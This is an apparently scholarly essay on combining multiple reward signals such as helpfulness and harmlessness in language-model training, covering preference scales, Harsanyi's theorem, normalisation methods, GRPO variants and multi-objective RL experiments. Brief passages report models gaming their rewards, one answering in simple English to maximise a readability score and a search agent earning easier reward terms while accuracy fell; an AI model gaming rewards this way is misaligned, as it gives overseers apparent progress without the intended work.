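The right-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that y wins. Halpern and colleagues describe the model as one of a family in which each annotator compares two underlying rewards with random noise added. The logarithm comes from one assumption about the noise, and normally distributed noise gives different scores for the same win rates. The table shows both sets of scores for four responses, each compared with a fixed reference response whose score is zero.

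| Win rate against the reference | Odds | Bradley-Terry score | Score with normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 91% | 10.1 | 2.31 | 1.34 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 | 3.09 |

Raising the chance that an annotator prefers a response from 50% to 91% adds 2.3 points to its Bradley-Terry score, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%, because each step multiplies the odds by about ten. The first step changes the annotator's choice in 41 of every 100 comparisons, and the second in 9 of every 1,000. If a developer fits separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and adds the scores with equal weights, a response that falls from 91% to 50% on helpfulness and rises from 99% to 99.9% on harmlessness keeps the same total reward. Accepting that trade might be the right policy, since rare harms can be terrible, but the annotators never endorsed it.

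Nobody asked the raters about lotteries either, but training treats the scores as VNM utilities because it maximises the policy's expected score, apart from the penalty for drift. Suppose a policy gives the 99% response half the time and the 50% response otherwise. Its average Bradley-Terry score is 2.30, almost the same as the 2.31 for always giving the 91% response, but it beats the reference in only 74.5% of comparisons. A developer who cared about win rates would therefore prefer the steady policy. So would a developer who used scores based on normal noise, which average 1.16 for the mixed policy and 1.34 for the steady one. The three scales rank the four responses in the same order and agree on every win rate in the table, but they differ on how much worse the lottery is than the 91% response.

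A ranking alone leaves even more undetermined. If we know only that C is more harmless than B and B more harmless than A, then harmlessness scores of 1, 3 and 4 fit, but so do 1, 1.1 and 4, or 1, 3.9 and 4. The ranking doesn't determine the scale's curvature, meaning how the gaps at the bottom compare with the gaps at the top, and a weighted sum depends on these gaps. Whether to add raw scores, their square roots or their logarithms is therefore a substantive choice about trade-offs, made before choosing any weights.

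Win rates carry more information than a ranking, and with enough data they can help to identify the noise. If x beats y 91% of the time and y beats z 91% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that x beats z 99.0% of the time, while normal noise predicts 99.6%. A developer could check which prediction is closer to the observed rate. But the better-fitting scale would still describe how consistently people choose, which can differ a great deal from how much is at stake. If two answers differ only in one misspelt word and 99% of annotators pick the correct one, their Bradley-Terry scores differ by 4.6 points, though the improvement is trivial. If annotators split evenly over whether a table of doses makes an answer more helpful, the scores with and without the table are equal, even if everyone thinks the table matters enormously. Greaves's objection to counting steps of happiness, that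 a difference can be easy to detect without being important, also applies here.

Direct ratings avoid the assumption about noise, but equal differences in rating still may not be equal differences in utility. A developer who averages a judge model's ratings of responses from 1 to 9 assumes that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 8 to 9, and instructing the model to use that scale doesn't establish this.

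### Asking about lotteries

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use one person's taste in fruit to explain a standard way to elicit VNM utilities. The best option gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any option in between, the person compares having it for certain with a gamble that yields either the best option or the worst. The option's utility is the probability of getting the best option at which the person is indifferent between the gamble and the certain option.

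The same procedure could work for harmlessness, with an evaluator who judges only that principle. Among the three responses about medicines, C is the most harmless, and A is the least harmless because it lists all the amounts. The evaluator compares always giving B with a policy that gives C with probability p and A otherwise, and p changes until the two seem equally harmless. If the scores of 1, 3 and 4 are VNM utilities, p must be two thirds, because 3 is two thirds of the way from 1 to 4. An evaluator who thinks that publishing the amounts is far worse than anything in B might require p to be 95%, which would make B's harmlessness 3.85 instead of 3 on the original scale.

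Changing the harmlessness score from 3 to 3.85, with the helpfulness scores unchanged, lets a weighted sum select B, which it never does on the original scores. B then has the highest weighted sum whenever harmlessness has between about 55% and 91% of the weight. So a developer who prefers B can keep the Pareto condition and say that the original harmlessness scores were not VNM utilities.

The Pareto argument can count against the raw sum. Compare B with a policy that gives A 29% of the time and C 71% of the time. The policy's expected raw scores are 5.45 for helpfulness and 3.13 for harmlessness, so its equal-weight sum is 8.58, against 8.5 for B, and a system trained on raw scores would choose the policy. By the evaluator's utilities, B is better on both principles, with 5.5 against 5.45 for helpfulness and 0.95 against 0.71 for harmlessness on the scale from 0 to 1. Adding scores that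 aren't VNM utilities can therefore lead to choosing a Pareto-dominated option, the same failure that advocates of the weighted sum attribute to nonlinear rules.

The elicited numbers would also need to be checked for consistency. If the evaluator places B 95% of the way from A to C and a fourth response 38% of the way, they should place the fourth response 40% of the way from A to B, since 0.38 divided by 0.95 is 0.4. Answers that fail such tests are not VNM utilities on any scale. The wording of the question also matters. Asking about 1,000 users, of whom 950 get C and 50 get A, matches how a deployed policy behaves, but an evaluator may reason that one copy of the list is enough for it to spread, and so answer differently than they would about a single conversation with a 5% risk of A.

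Halpern and colleagues list demonstrations, ratings, critiques, comments in ordinary language and comparisons as the kinds of feedback used in alignment. Choices between lotteries are not on the list, but they could be collected with few changes to existing methods, since an annotator who can compare two responses can also compare one response with a lottery between two others at stated probabilities. Answers to a few dozen such questions for each principle would show whether the reward model's scores even roughly match the utilities that Harsanyi's theorem requires.

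## Units, zero points and the meaning of a weight

Scores have arbitrary units and zero points, even when a developer elicits them through choices between lotteries. Weights set how much a unit on one scale counts relative to a unit on another, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units.

On the original scores, C beats A only when harmlessness has more than 62.5% of the weight. If a developer doubles every harmlessness score, the threshold falls to about 45%, so equal weights now select C even though the responses haven't changed. A developer could avoid this problem by asking whether the harmlessness gained in going from A to C is worth more than the helpfulness lost, and working out the weights from the answer.

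### What each rule has to compare

The table shows how two changes of scale affect three rules. Each cell gives the selected response, followed by the values for A, B and C.

| Scores | Equal-weight sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A (10, 8.5, 8) | B (9, 16.5, 16) | C (1, 3, 4) |
| Harmlessness doubled | C (11, 11.5, 12) | B (18, 33, 32) | B (2, 5.5, 4) |
| 2 added to helpfulness | A (12, 10.5, 10) | C (11, 22.5, 24) | C (1, 3, 4) |

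Doubling harmlessness doubles every product, so B still has the highest product. Adding 2 to helpfulness adds 2 to every sum, so A still has the highest sum. But it raises C's helpfulness by half and B's by only 36%, which gives C the highest product. In the last row, C still wins under maximin only because helpfulness is never the lower score. Adding 2 to harmlessness instead would give minimums of 3, 5 and 4, and B would win.

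Sen studied such rules by asking which changes of scale leave their rankings unchanged. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1976), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, applied his framework to five sets of axioms that differ mainly in what the planner knows about people's utilities. A weighted sum requires comparable units. Its ranking does not change if we add a different constant to each component's scores, or multiply all the scores by the same positive number. The ranking depends on how one component's gain compares with another's loss, but not on which component is better off.

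Maximin needs comparable levels, because it has to identify the lowest score, but it doesn't need the gaps between scores to be meaningful. Taking the square root of every score gives B the highest sum instead of A, but C still has the highest minimum.

Nash welfare needs a zero point for each component but no common unit. In bargaining theory, the zero is what each party gets if the talks fail. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, since only the differences between them affect predicted win rates. A developer who multiplies two such scores therefore has to choose a zero point for each, and the last row of the table shows that this choice can determine whether B or C scores higher.

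The common-unit requirement is another form of one of Harsanyi's premises, the VNM independence axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking. d’Aspremont and Mongin's *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem* proves that a ranking of score lists satisfies independence exactly when it is unchanged by separate shifts and a common change of unit. Suppose one policy gives A half the time, another gives C half the time, and both otherwise give a response that scores (2, 6). Their expected scores are (5.5, 3.5) and (3, 5), which are the scores of A and C halved, with 1 added to helpfulness and 3 to harmlessness. Mixing in the third response therefore has the same effect as a change of scale. The equal-weight sum ranks A above C before the mixing and the policy with A first after it. The product, applied to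 expected scores, ranks C above A by 16 to 9 before the mixing, but ranks the policy with A first by 19.25 to 15 after it.

d’Aspremont and Mongin show that if the ranking also satisfies strict Pareto and anonymity, it must be the equal-weight sum. This doesn't help a developer choose units, because the units must be fixed before anonymity can be applied. On the original scores, anonymity makes (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally good. If harmlessness, the second score, is doubled, anonymity makes (9, 2) and (2, 9) equally good. In the original units those are (9, 1) and (2, 4.5), whose sums are 10 and 6.5.

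If a developer can compare neither units nor levels across the two scales, and neither scale has a meaningful zero point, then changing the unit and zero of each scale separately should not affect how two responses are ranked. Such changes can turn any conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness into any other, so all conflicts must have the same result. They can't all be ties, because (9, 1) and (10, 2) would then both tie with (4, 4), and therefore with each other, although (10, 2) is better on both principles. So the same principle must decide every conflict, however small the gain on it and however large the loss on the other.

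This is a two-component case of a result in the tradition of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule for combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid such results is to use richer information about well-being, including comparisons between people. The argument above also assumes that the ranking of two responses depends only on their own scores, so it does not apply to normalisation methods that use the scores of other responses as well.

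### Units taken from the options

Range normalisation scores each component's worst option 0 and its best option 1. Economists call the sum of these scores relative utilitarianism. Among A, B and C, helpfulness has a range of 5 points and harmlessness a range of 3, so a point of harmlessness counts for 5/3 as much as a point of helpfulness. This is the exchange rate at which A and C tie, because each is best on one principle and worst on the other, for a total of 1.

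Variance normalisation instead divides each component's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. The next table shows the share of the weight that each method effectively gives harmlessness on the original scale, and the response it selects. The second and third rows each add one response that no sensible rule would choose.

| Options | Range normalisation | Variance normalisation |
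|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 62.5%, A and C tie | 62.7%, C |
| A, B, C and a response scoring (4, 0) | 55.6%, A | 56.4%, A |
| A, B, C and a response scoring (0, 1) | 75.0%, C | 71.3%, C |
| A, B and three copies of C | 62.5%, A and C tie | 62.4%, A |

A bad option can thus determine which of two good options is chosen, by stretching one of the scales. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing this about range normalisation in 1951. Variance normalisation also depends on how often each option appears, although the margins in the first and last rows are tiny.

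Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They start from Harsanyi's theorem, which leaves the weights open, and ask what would determine them. They distinguish the menu, which contains the options currently available, from the larger set of all possible options. They then show that no rule can meet five conditions together:

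1. The social ranking satisfies the VNM axioms.
2. It satisfies the Pareto principle.
3. It is anonymous.
4. It ignores preferences about options outside the menu.
5. Removing options from the menu never changes the ranking of those that remain.

Weakening the fourth or the fifth condition gives two possible rules, both of which sum range-normalised utilities. The range runs from each person's worst to best option on the menu if the menu may matter, and over all possible options if outside options may matter. The proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. If there are fewer than 2n + 1 options, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

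The result favours range normalisation over variance normalisation mainly because of how Peitler and Schlag weaken the conditions. In the menu version, removing an option must not change the ranking if each person is indifferent between that option and some lottery over the others. Such an option lies within everyone's existing range, so under this condition only the endpoints matter. Variance normalisation violates the condition because removing an option from the middle changes the standard deviation. A developer who thinks that the middle options carry information about the scale has no reason to accept the condition or the result.

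The choice between the two ranges can change which option wins. Peitler and Schlag borrow a case in which four of five children prefer x to y because x gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness, which y would cure and x would not. With only x and y on the menu, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so x wins by four to one. If the scales also cover outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to their scores, so y wins. Menu normalisation turns any choice between two options into a majority vote, which ignores how much each side has at stake.

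A wider set of options avoids that result, but someone has to decide how wide. If the possible responses include instructions for a nerve agent, the harmlessness range becomes so large that the difference between A and C is tiny relative to it. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who may tailor the context to each application can justify almost any choice. They recommend the menu version for bargaining and the wider version for public policy, where a government makes many successive decisions that need to be consistent.

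*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for normalizing by variance rather than range. It is mainly about how to weigh rival moral theories, but the argument applies to any set of scales. It aims to give each component "equal say", and it measures a component's say by how far its scores are from being the same for every option. If distance is measured in the ordinary straight-line way, a component's say is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. If only the largest deviation counts, it is proportional to their range, so the formal argument alone doesn't decide between variance and range.

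The paper's examples make a stronger case. Range normalisation gives too much influence to a scale that sorts options into two groups and too little to one with a few extreme values. Suppose that 50 of 100 responses are acceptable on harmlessness and score 1, while the other 50 score 0. On helpfulness, 49 responses score 4.5, 49 score 5.5, one scores 0 and one scores 10. Under range normalisation, becoming acceptable counts as much as 10 points of helpfulness, because the two extreme responses set the range. Under variance normalisation, it counts as much as about 1.7 points.

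The same paper argues against normalising separately for each decision, because this makes every decision equally important to every component, even when a component has hardly anything at stake. It can also produce cycles. Suppose helpfulness ranks three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, honesty ranks them Y, Z, X, and harmlessness ranks them Z, X, Y. If we normalise each pair separately, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two components to one. Normalising over all the decisions an agent might face avoids both problems, but requires an assumption about how likely each set of options is.

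Economists sometimes avoid normalisation by using money as the common unit. Peitler and Schlag point out that the ranking can then depend on which good serves as money. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, suggest looking at the median person's gain in money terms as well as the average. The median doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, but they show that ranking policies by it violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition. A median would also be of little use for two principles.

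### Normalised rewards in language-model training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, normalises rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of responses to the prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

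Developers with several rewards often add them and then normalise the total. This divides every reward by the same number, so it preserves the exchange rate between them, and the reward that varies most still has the most influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, when the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, a reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98.

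If the units are right, a reward that varies more should have more influence, because more is at stake. But the spread is often an accident of how the reward model was built. Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. Under plain GRPO, a Llama model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and in one example it scored 0.99 for readability by answering in simple English. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation before adding them gave 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A judge model preferred these translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for plain GRPO's. Plain GRPO added the rewards without weights in this comparison, so a lower weight on readability might have had a similar effect.

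Liu and colleagues use the same kind of normalisation in GDPO, but they multiply the normalised rewards by chosen weights before adding them, then rescale the sums across the whole training batch. Other researchers have adopted GDPO for turning musical scores into computer programs (*Decomposer*, 2026) and for training a search agent (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026).

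GDPO also has a benefit unrelated to weights, which is that it distinguishes some outcomes that plain GRPO treats alike. Suppose a group has two responses and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on calling software tools, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 81% of the time with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76% with GRPO. These gains don't show that GDPO's implicit exchange rates are better, since the finer distinctions may explain them.

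Ichihara and colleagues prove that, after separate normalisation, the order of responses within a group no longer depends on any reward's unit or zero point. They present this as an advantage, because developers can use existing reward models without tuning their scales. But the same requirement made one principle win every conflict when the ranking used only two responses' scores. Separate normalisation avoids that result by using the rest of the group, which doesn't work when the group has too little variety. If every response in a group is either A or C, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly under equal weights, and training favours neither response. Under unequal weights, the principle with the larger weight wins, even if its scores for A and C differ by only a hundredth of a point.

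The effective weights also change during training. Suppose that a developer samples 16 responses per prompt and one reward is 1 if a response is within a length limit and 0 otherwise. When half of the responses are too long, the normalised rewards for short and long responses differ by about 1.9. When only one response is too long, they differ by 4. The penalty for exceeding the limit has roughly doubled relative to a reward whose spread stayed the same, even though the developer's chosen weights are unchanged. Once every response is within the limit, the length reward has no effect.

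Changing the stated weights may also do little when one reward is much easier to earn than another, as Liu and colleagues found. In their experiment on mathematics problems, they kept the weight on correct answers at 1 and reduced the weight on staying within a length limit from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. On a set of competition problems, the share of answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with either GRPO or GDPO. It rose clearly only when the weight fell to 0.25. The exchange rate set by the weights matters when the model must choose between responses that trade one reward for the other, and the model faces few such choices when it can easily meet the limit.

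A developer who wants stable exchange rates could measure each reward's standard deviation once, on the starting model's answers to a broad set of prompts, and divide the reward by that number throughout training. A trivial difference in harmlessness between two poems would then remain trivial, instead of counting as much as the difference between A and C. The units would still depend on which prompts the developer chose.

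## Fixed weights and weights that depend on the options

Once a developer has chosen the units, Harsanyi's premises require the same weights for every set of options. Nash welfare and similar rules can also behave like a weighted sum for any one set of options, but their weights change with the options.

### What a weighted sum can select

Among the three responses about medicines, A has the highest weighted sum when the helpfulness weight is above 0.375, and C does when the weight is below 0.375. B never has the highest sum because it lies just under the line from A to C on a graph of the two scores. If B's harmlessness score were 3.2 instead of 3, B would lie above the line and have the highest sum for helpfulness weights between about 0.35 and 0.39.

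The convex hull of a set of options, plotted by their rewards, is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Options with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and a higher sum corresponds to a line further out. The winning option is where the outermost of these lines touches the hull, so no fixed weights can select an option inside a dent.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study an agent that acts for two principals, meaning the people or organisations whose interests it serves. They assume that the agent can pick one of several policies at random at the start and then follow it. The attainable pairs of expected utilities then form a convex set, which has no dents. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy helps one principal without hurting the other, exactly when it maximises some weighted sum with no negative weights.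 There is a minor exception when a weight is zero, because a worse option can then tie for the maximum. For example, if helpfulness has all the weight, A ties with a response that scores (9, 0), although A is better. With a finite number of policies to mix, positive weights are enough to reach every Pareto-optimal policy, and they avoid this problem.

A policy can be optimal for some weights without being the only optimum. At w = 0.375, every mixture of A and C has a sum of 4, so the weights don't determine how often the policy should give A. In language-model training, the penalty for drift usually breaks such ties. The sum minus the usual penalty is highest when each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times an exponential function of its sum. If A, B and C start out equally likely, B, whose sum is 3.94 at this w, keeps a probability of 21% when the penalty's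 coefficient is 0.1 and about 0.1% when it is 0.01. A trained model may therefore still give B sometimes, but B will not be its most likely response unless the starting model already favoured it.

Any rule that selects a Pareto-optimal policy from a set of options therefore selects one that maximizes some weighted sum of rewards over that set. Someone who rejects Harsanyi's conclusion can accept this and deny only that the same weights apply to every set of options.

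### The weights implied by a nonlinear rule

This example applies Nash welfare to expected scores, not to each response separately. A policy that gives A with probability t and C otherwise has expected scores of 4 + 5t and 4 − 3t. Their product, 16 + 8t − 15t², is highest when t is 4/15, or about 27%, which gives expected scores of about (5.33, 3.2).

The implied weights are the slopes of the welfare function at this point, scaled to sum to 1. The product of the two scores rises by 3.2 per point of helpfulness and by 5.33 per point of harmlessness, so the weights are 0.375 for helpfulness and 0.625 for harmlessness.

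To see why these weights work, suppose some other policy had a higher weighted sum. Mixing in a little of it would raise the product, because for small changes the product changes in proportion to the weighted sum. But the product was already as high as possible, so no such policy exists. The same argument works for any smooth welfare function when policies can be mixed.

| Options | How often Nash welfare gives A | Expected scores | Implied weights |
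|---|---|---|---|
| A = (9, 1), C = (4, 4) | 27% | (5.33, 3.2) | 0.375 and 0.625 |
| A = (12, 1), C = (4, 4) | 42% | (7.33, 2.75) | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| A = (9, 1), C = (4, 7) | 18% | (4.92, 5.9) | 0.55 and 0.45 |

When A becomes more helpful, the policy gives it more often, but each point of helpfulness counts for less because there are now more points. With fixed weights of 0.375 and 0.625, however, the improved A has a weighted sum of 5.125 against 4 for C, so the policy gives A every time.

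Nash welfare ranks pairs of expected scores in the same order throughout the table, even though the implied weights change. Under range normalisation, by contrast, adding a bad option can reverse the ranking of two good ones.

A developer can check whether their own judgements fit fixed weights. Suppose they prefer C to A because A is too dangerous. This preference requires a helpfulness weight of at most 0.375. On another prompt, they prefer a response that scores (4, 7) to one that scores (1, 9) because the second is almost useless. This preference requires a helpfulness weight of at least 0.4. Both judgements seem reasonable, and ranking responses by the product of their scores gives both, but no fixed weights can.

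A defender of fixed weights can reply that the scores are on the wrong scale. If we replace each score with its logarithm, an equal-weight sum ranks single responses exactly as the product does and fits both judgements. Only choices between lotteries over responses could show whether the weights vary or the scale is wrong.

### Principles with different discount rates

Even someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's premises may need changing weights when a system acts over many steps. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers principles with different discount factors. A discount factor is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now.

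In his example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 each time, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weights.

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same plans with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

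Pitis proves that this problem is general. He adds a premise to Harsanyi's, dynamic consistency, which requires the agent's ranking today of plans that start tomorrow to match its ranking of them tomorrow. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values that two principles assign to such a plan, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be the principles' discount factors. Today the agent ranks these plans by w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. Tomorrow, with the same weights, it will rank them by w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. If both weights are nonzero and the two values can vary separately, the rankings agree only when γ₁ equals γ₂, so constant weights violate dynamic consistency whenever the discount factors differ.

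He solves this by multiplying each principle's weight by its discount factor after every step. After the first step, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Playing again before starting work is then worth 2.68, while starting work immediately is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The aggregate is still a weighted sum at each step, and the agent needs to track only one extra number per principle.

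A drawback of this solution is that the more patient principle gradually takes over. After ten steps, play has only 0.3% as much weight as work. Pitis also objects to letting the preferences at the first step govern all later steps. He proposes a compromise that pulls the weights partway back towards their current starting values at each step, and tests it on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. If the agent commits fully to its first plan, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its preferences at the first step. With 90% of the old weights carried over at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is still worth 3.105 by those preferences. With nothing carried over, the value falls to 2.635.

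The theorem matters little for training that scores single responses, since there are no later steps to discount. It matters more for agents that carry out long tasks. Even there, a developer who chooses the discount factors can give every principle the same one and keep constant weights. Using the same discount factor is harder to justify when the components are people who differ in patience. Pitis leaves open whether there is one correct discount rate for everyone.

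### Principals with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens to the weights when they don't. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) published a version of the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the cake's colour.

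A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can't carry out this policy, because giving Alice the whole cake is best only if her weight is at least two thirds, and giving it to Bob is best only if her weight is at most one third. Breaking ties by colour isn't enough. With Alice's weight at exactly two thirds, the robot could give her the whole cake when it is red and split it when it is green, but she would then expect 29 and Bob only 18.

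The solution is to multiply each principal's weight by the probability that they gave to what the robot observes. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27, splitting it is worth 20 and giving it to Bob is worth 3. The calculation resembles Bayesian updating, except that predicting the evidence well increases a person's weight rather than a hypothesis's probability. In Critch's general result, the agent also uses each principal's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that principal.

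The bet gives Alice and Bob a combined utility of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake gives 40. They agree to the bet only because each expects to win. Critch and Russell assume that each knows what the other believes and still disagrees, so the agreement doesn't come from ignorance of the other's view. Even so, one of them is badly wrong. Pitis objects that the method gives socially worse outcomes when the agent has better information than its principals, and suggests trying to unify their probabilities.

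I think that objection is decisive for principles. A harmlessness score has no beliefs, though the models that produce two scores may rest on different assumptions, for instance about how many people who ask about medicines mean harm. A developer who notices this should find the best estimate and use it for both scores, not give helpfulness more weight because its model predicted the users better. The objection is less clearly decisive for people, who may refuse to let anyone else's probabilities govern a decision made for them.

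### Training on a fixed weighted sum

A bad result with fixed weights can mean either that the weighted sum ranks policies badly or that training failed to find a policy with a high sum. Many researchers who report trouble with fixed weights blame the sum. A developer can tell which problem they have by comparing the trained model's sum with that of a model they would prefer. If the preferred model has the higher sum, training failed. If it has the lower sum, the weights, the scores or the rule itself must change, and more effective training would only make the result worse.

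Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes what looks like a failure of the reward. He trained an agent to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a correctness score (F1) plus a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, minus penalties for costly searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. By about step 1,000, the training score had reached roughly 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent was earning reward from the easier terms without getting more answers right. A collapse followed, and raising the limit on response length did not stop it.

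Verma then multiplied the other four terms by a gate that depends on correctness. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. The weight on supported answers therefore depends on how correct the answer is, so the reward is no longer a fixed weighted sum. The gate also removes the penalties for wasteful searching when the answer is completely wrong. Verma reports that the gate stopped the agent from sacrificing correctness, and that training without it gave worse results. However, these are one author's runs, and several tests of the individual terms were unfinished.

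Verma argues that changing the weights would only have moved the problem. That seems too strong, because the bonus is bounded, so with a small enough weight it could never make up for losing a correct answer. But a weight that small might not teach the agent to search properly, which is a good practical reason for the gate.

Lu and Jiang (2026) ran the broadest test of these methods in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They trained nine models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared nine ways of combining rewards, including a fixed weighted sum. They define interference as one objective falling well below its peak while another improves. On a set of mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, this happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models.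 One of these models reached 53.5% accuracy when trained on accuracy alone, but only 35.9% when trained on the equal-weight sum of all three rewards.

Part of this may be the trade-off that the weights imply. Lu and Jiang built a controller, COVER, that raises an objective's weight when training seems to be neglecting it. In its strongest setting, accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight. Final accuracy was 0.435, up from 0.358 with the fixed sum, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. With equal weights, these two scores total 1.32 for the fixed sum and 1.29 for COVER. A developer who still prefers COVER's model probably thinks a correct answer is worth more than the equal weights allowed, which is an objection to the weights rather than the optimiser.

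Lu and Jiang also derive a condition that helps to detect such trade-offs. For a small training step, an objective's average score rises if its covariance with the total reward is positive and falls if the covariance is negative. A positive covariance means that the model's higher-reward responses also tend to score higher on that objective. For a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time, the covariance between harmlessness and the weighted sum is 2.25 − 6w. This becomes negative when the helpfulness weight passes 0.375, which is also where A's sum overtakes C's. Above that weight, harmlessness falls during training because the weights favour A, and an optimiser that prevented the fall would not be maximising the weighted sum.

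The condition fits one of their experiments better than the other. In a test of instruction following, helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of training prompts and ended slightly below its starting level. On the mathematics problems, accuracy had a negative covariance on almost no prompts, yet it fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall near policies that favour easy objectives, especially when the model rarely produces the best response. Another of their results also points to an optimisation problem, since the outcome depended on more than the weights. With the same weights and the same Qwen3 model, the fixed sum lost 0.20 of accuracy from its peak under one training algorithm but showed no interference under GRPO.

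*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights provably miss the parts of the Pareto front that curve inward. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome beats on every objective. This is consistent with Critch and Russell, because their agent can choose at random between complete policies, whereas a single network may have no parameter setting that reproduces a given mixture of two others. The paper adjusts the weights during training and reports better results on all objectives in fewer steps. But changing the weights during training isn't enough by itself. In Lu and Jiang's comparison, this method had similar trouble, and accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

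Adjusting the weights during training sometimes only makes training faster. *SAW* (2026) adjusts them according to the stage of training. On a tool-calling task, a small model learned the required format sooner with this method, but both rewards ended at about the same level as without it. The gains were larger on a summarisation task in which the rewards did not level off.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, explicitly target an optimisation failure. They keep the weighted sum as the underlying objective, but argue that training can stop where the pulls of different rewards cancel, even though letting one reward fall temporarily would lead to a better policy. Their method reduces the penalty from one reward when the others gain enough. A judge model gave answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way an average of 7.49 for helpfulness and harmlessness,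 against 7.13 for the best alternative. None of the alternatives was trained directly on a fixed weighted sum, so the comparison doesn't show that such training gets stuck.

Results can also conflict between tasks. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) reports that its method, PAMA, beat a fixed weighted sum on models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters, with rewards such as sentiment and length. In Lu and Jiang's mathematics experiments, PAMA failed to learn. PAMA treats negative advantages as zero and chooses weights that minimize the combined advantage, so only the smallest advantage counts. A correct answer that is longer than average therefore has a length advantage of zero and no effect on training, which may explain the failure.

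A developer who is unsure about the weights could train several models and compare them. Kim and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds a small portfolio of policies such that, for any weights, at least one has a nearly optimal weighted sum. On four tasks, the largest portfolios contained three to six policies. For one task with four rewards, the algorithm considered 14,911 combinations of weights, trained only 11 or 12 policies and kept five. On a mathematics task with two rewards, it avoided only about a fifth of the training runs.

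A few policies can be enough because many weights select the same one. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, equal weights on two rewards gave almost the same answer as putting all the weight on the second, while weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 gave a noticeably different one. Trying evenly spaced weights can therefore waste training runs on nearly identical policies.

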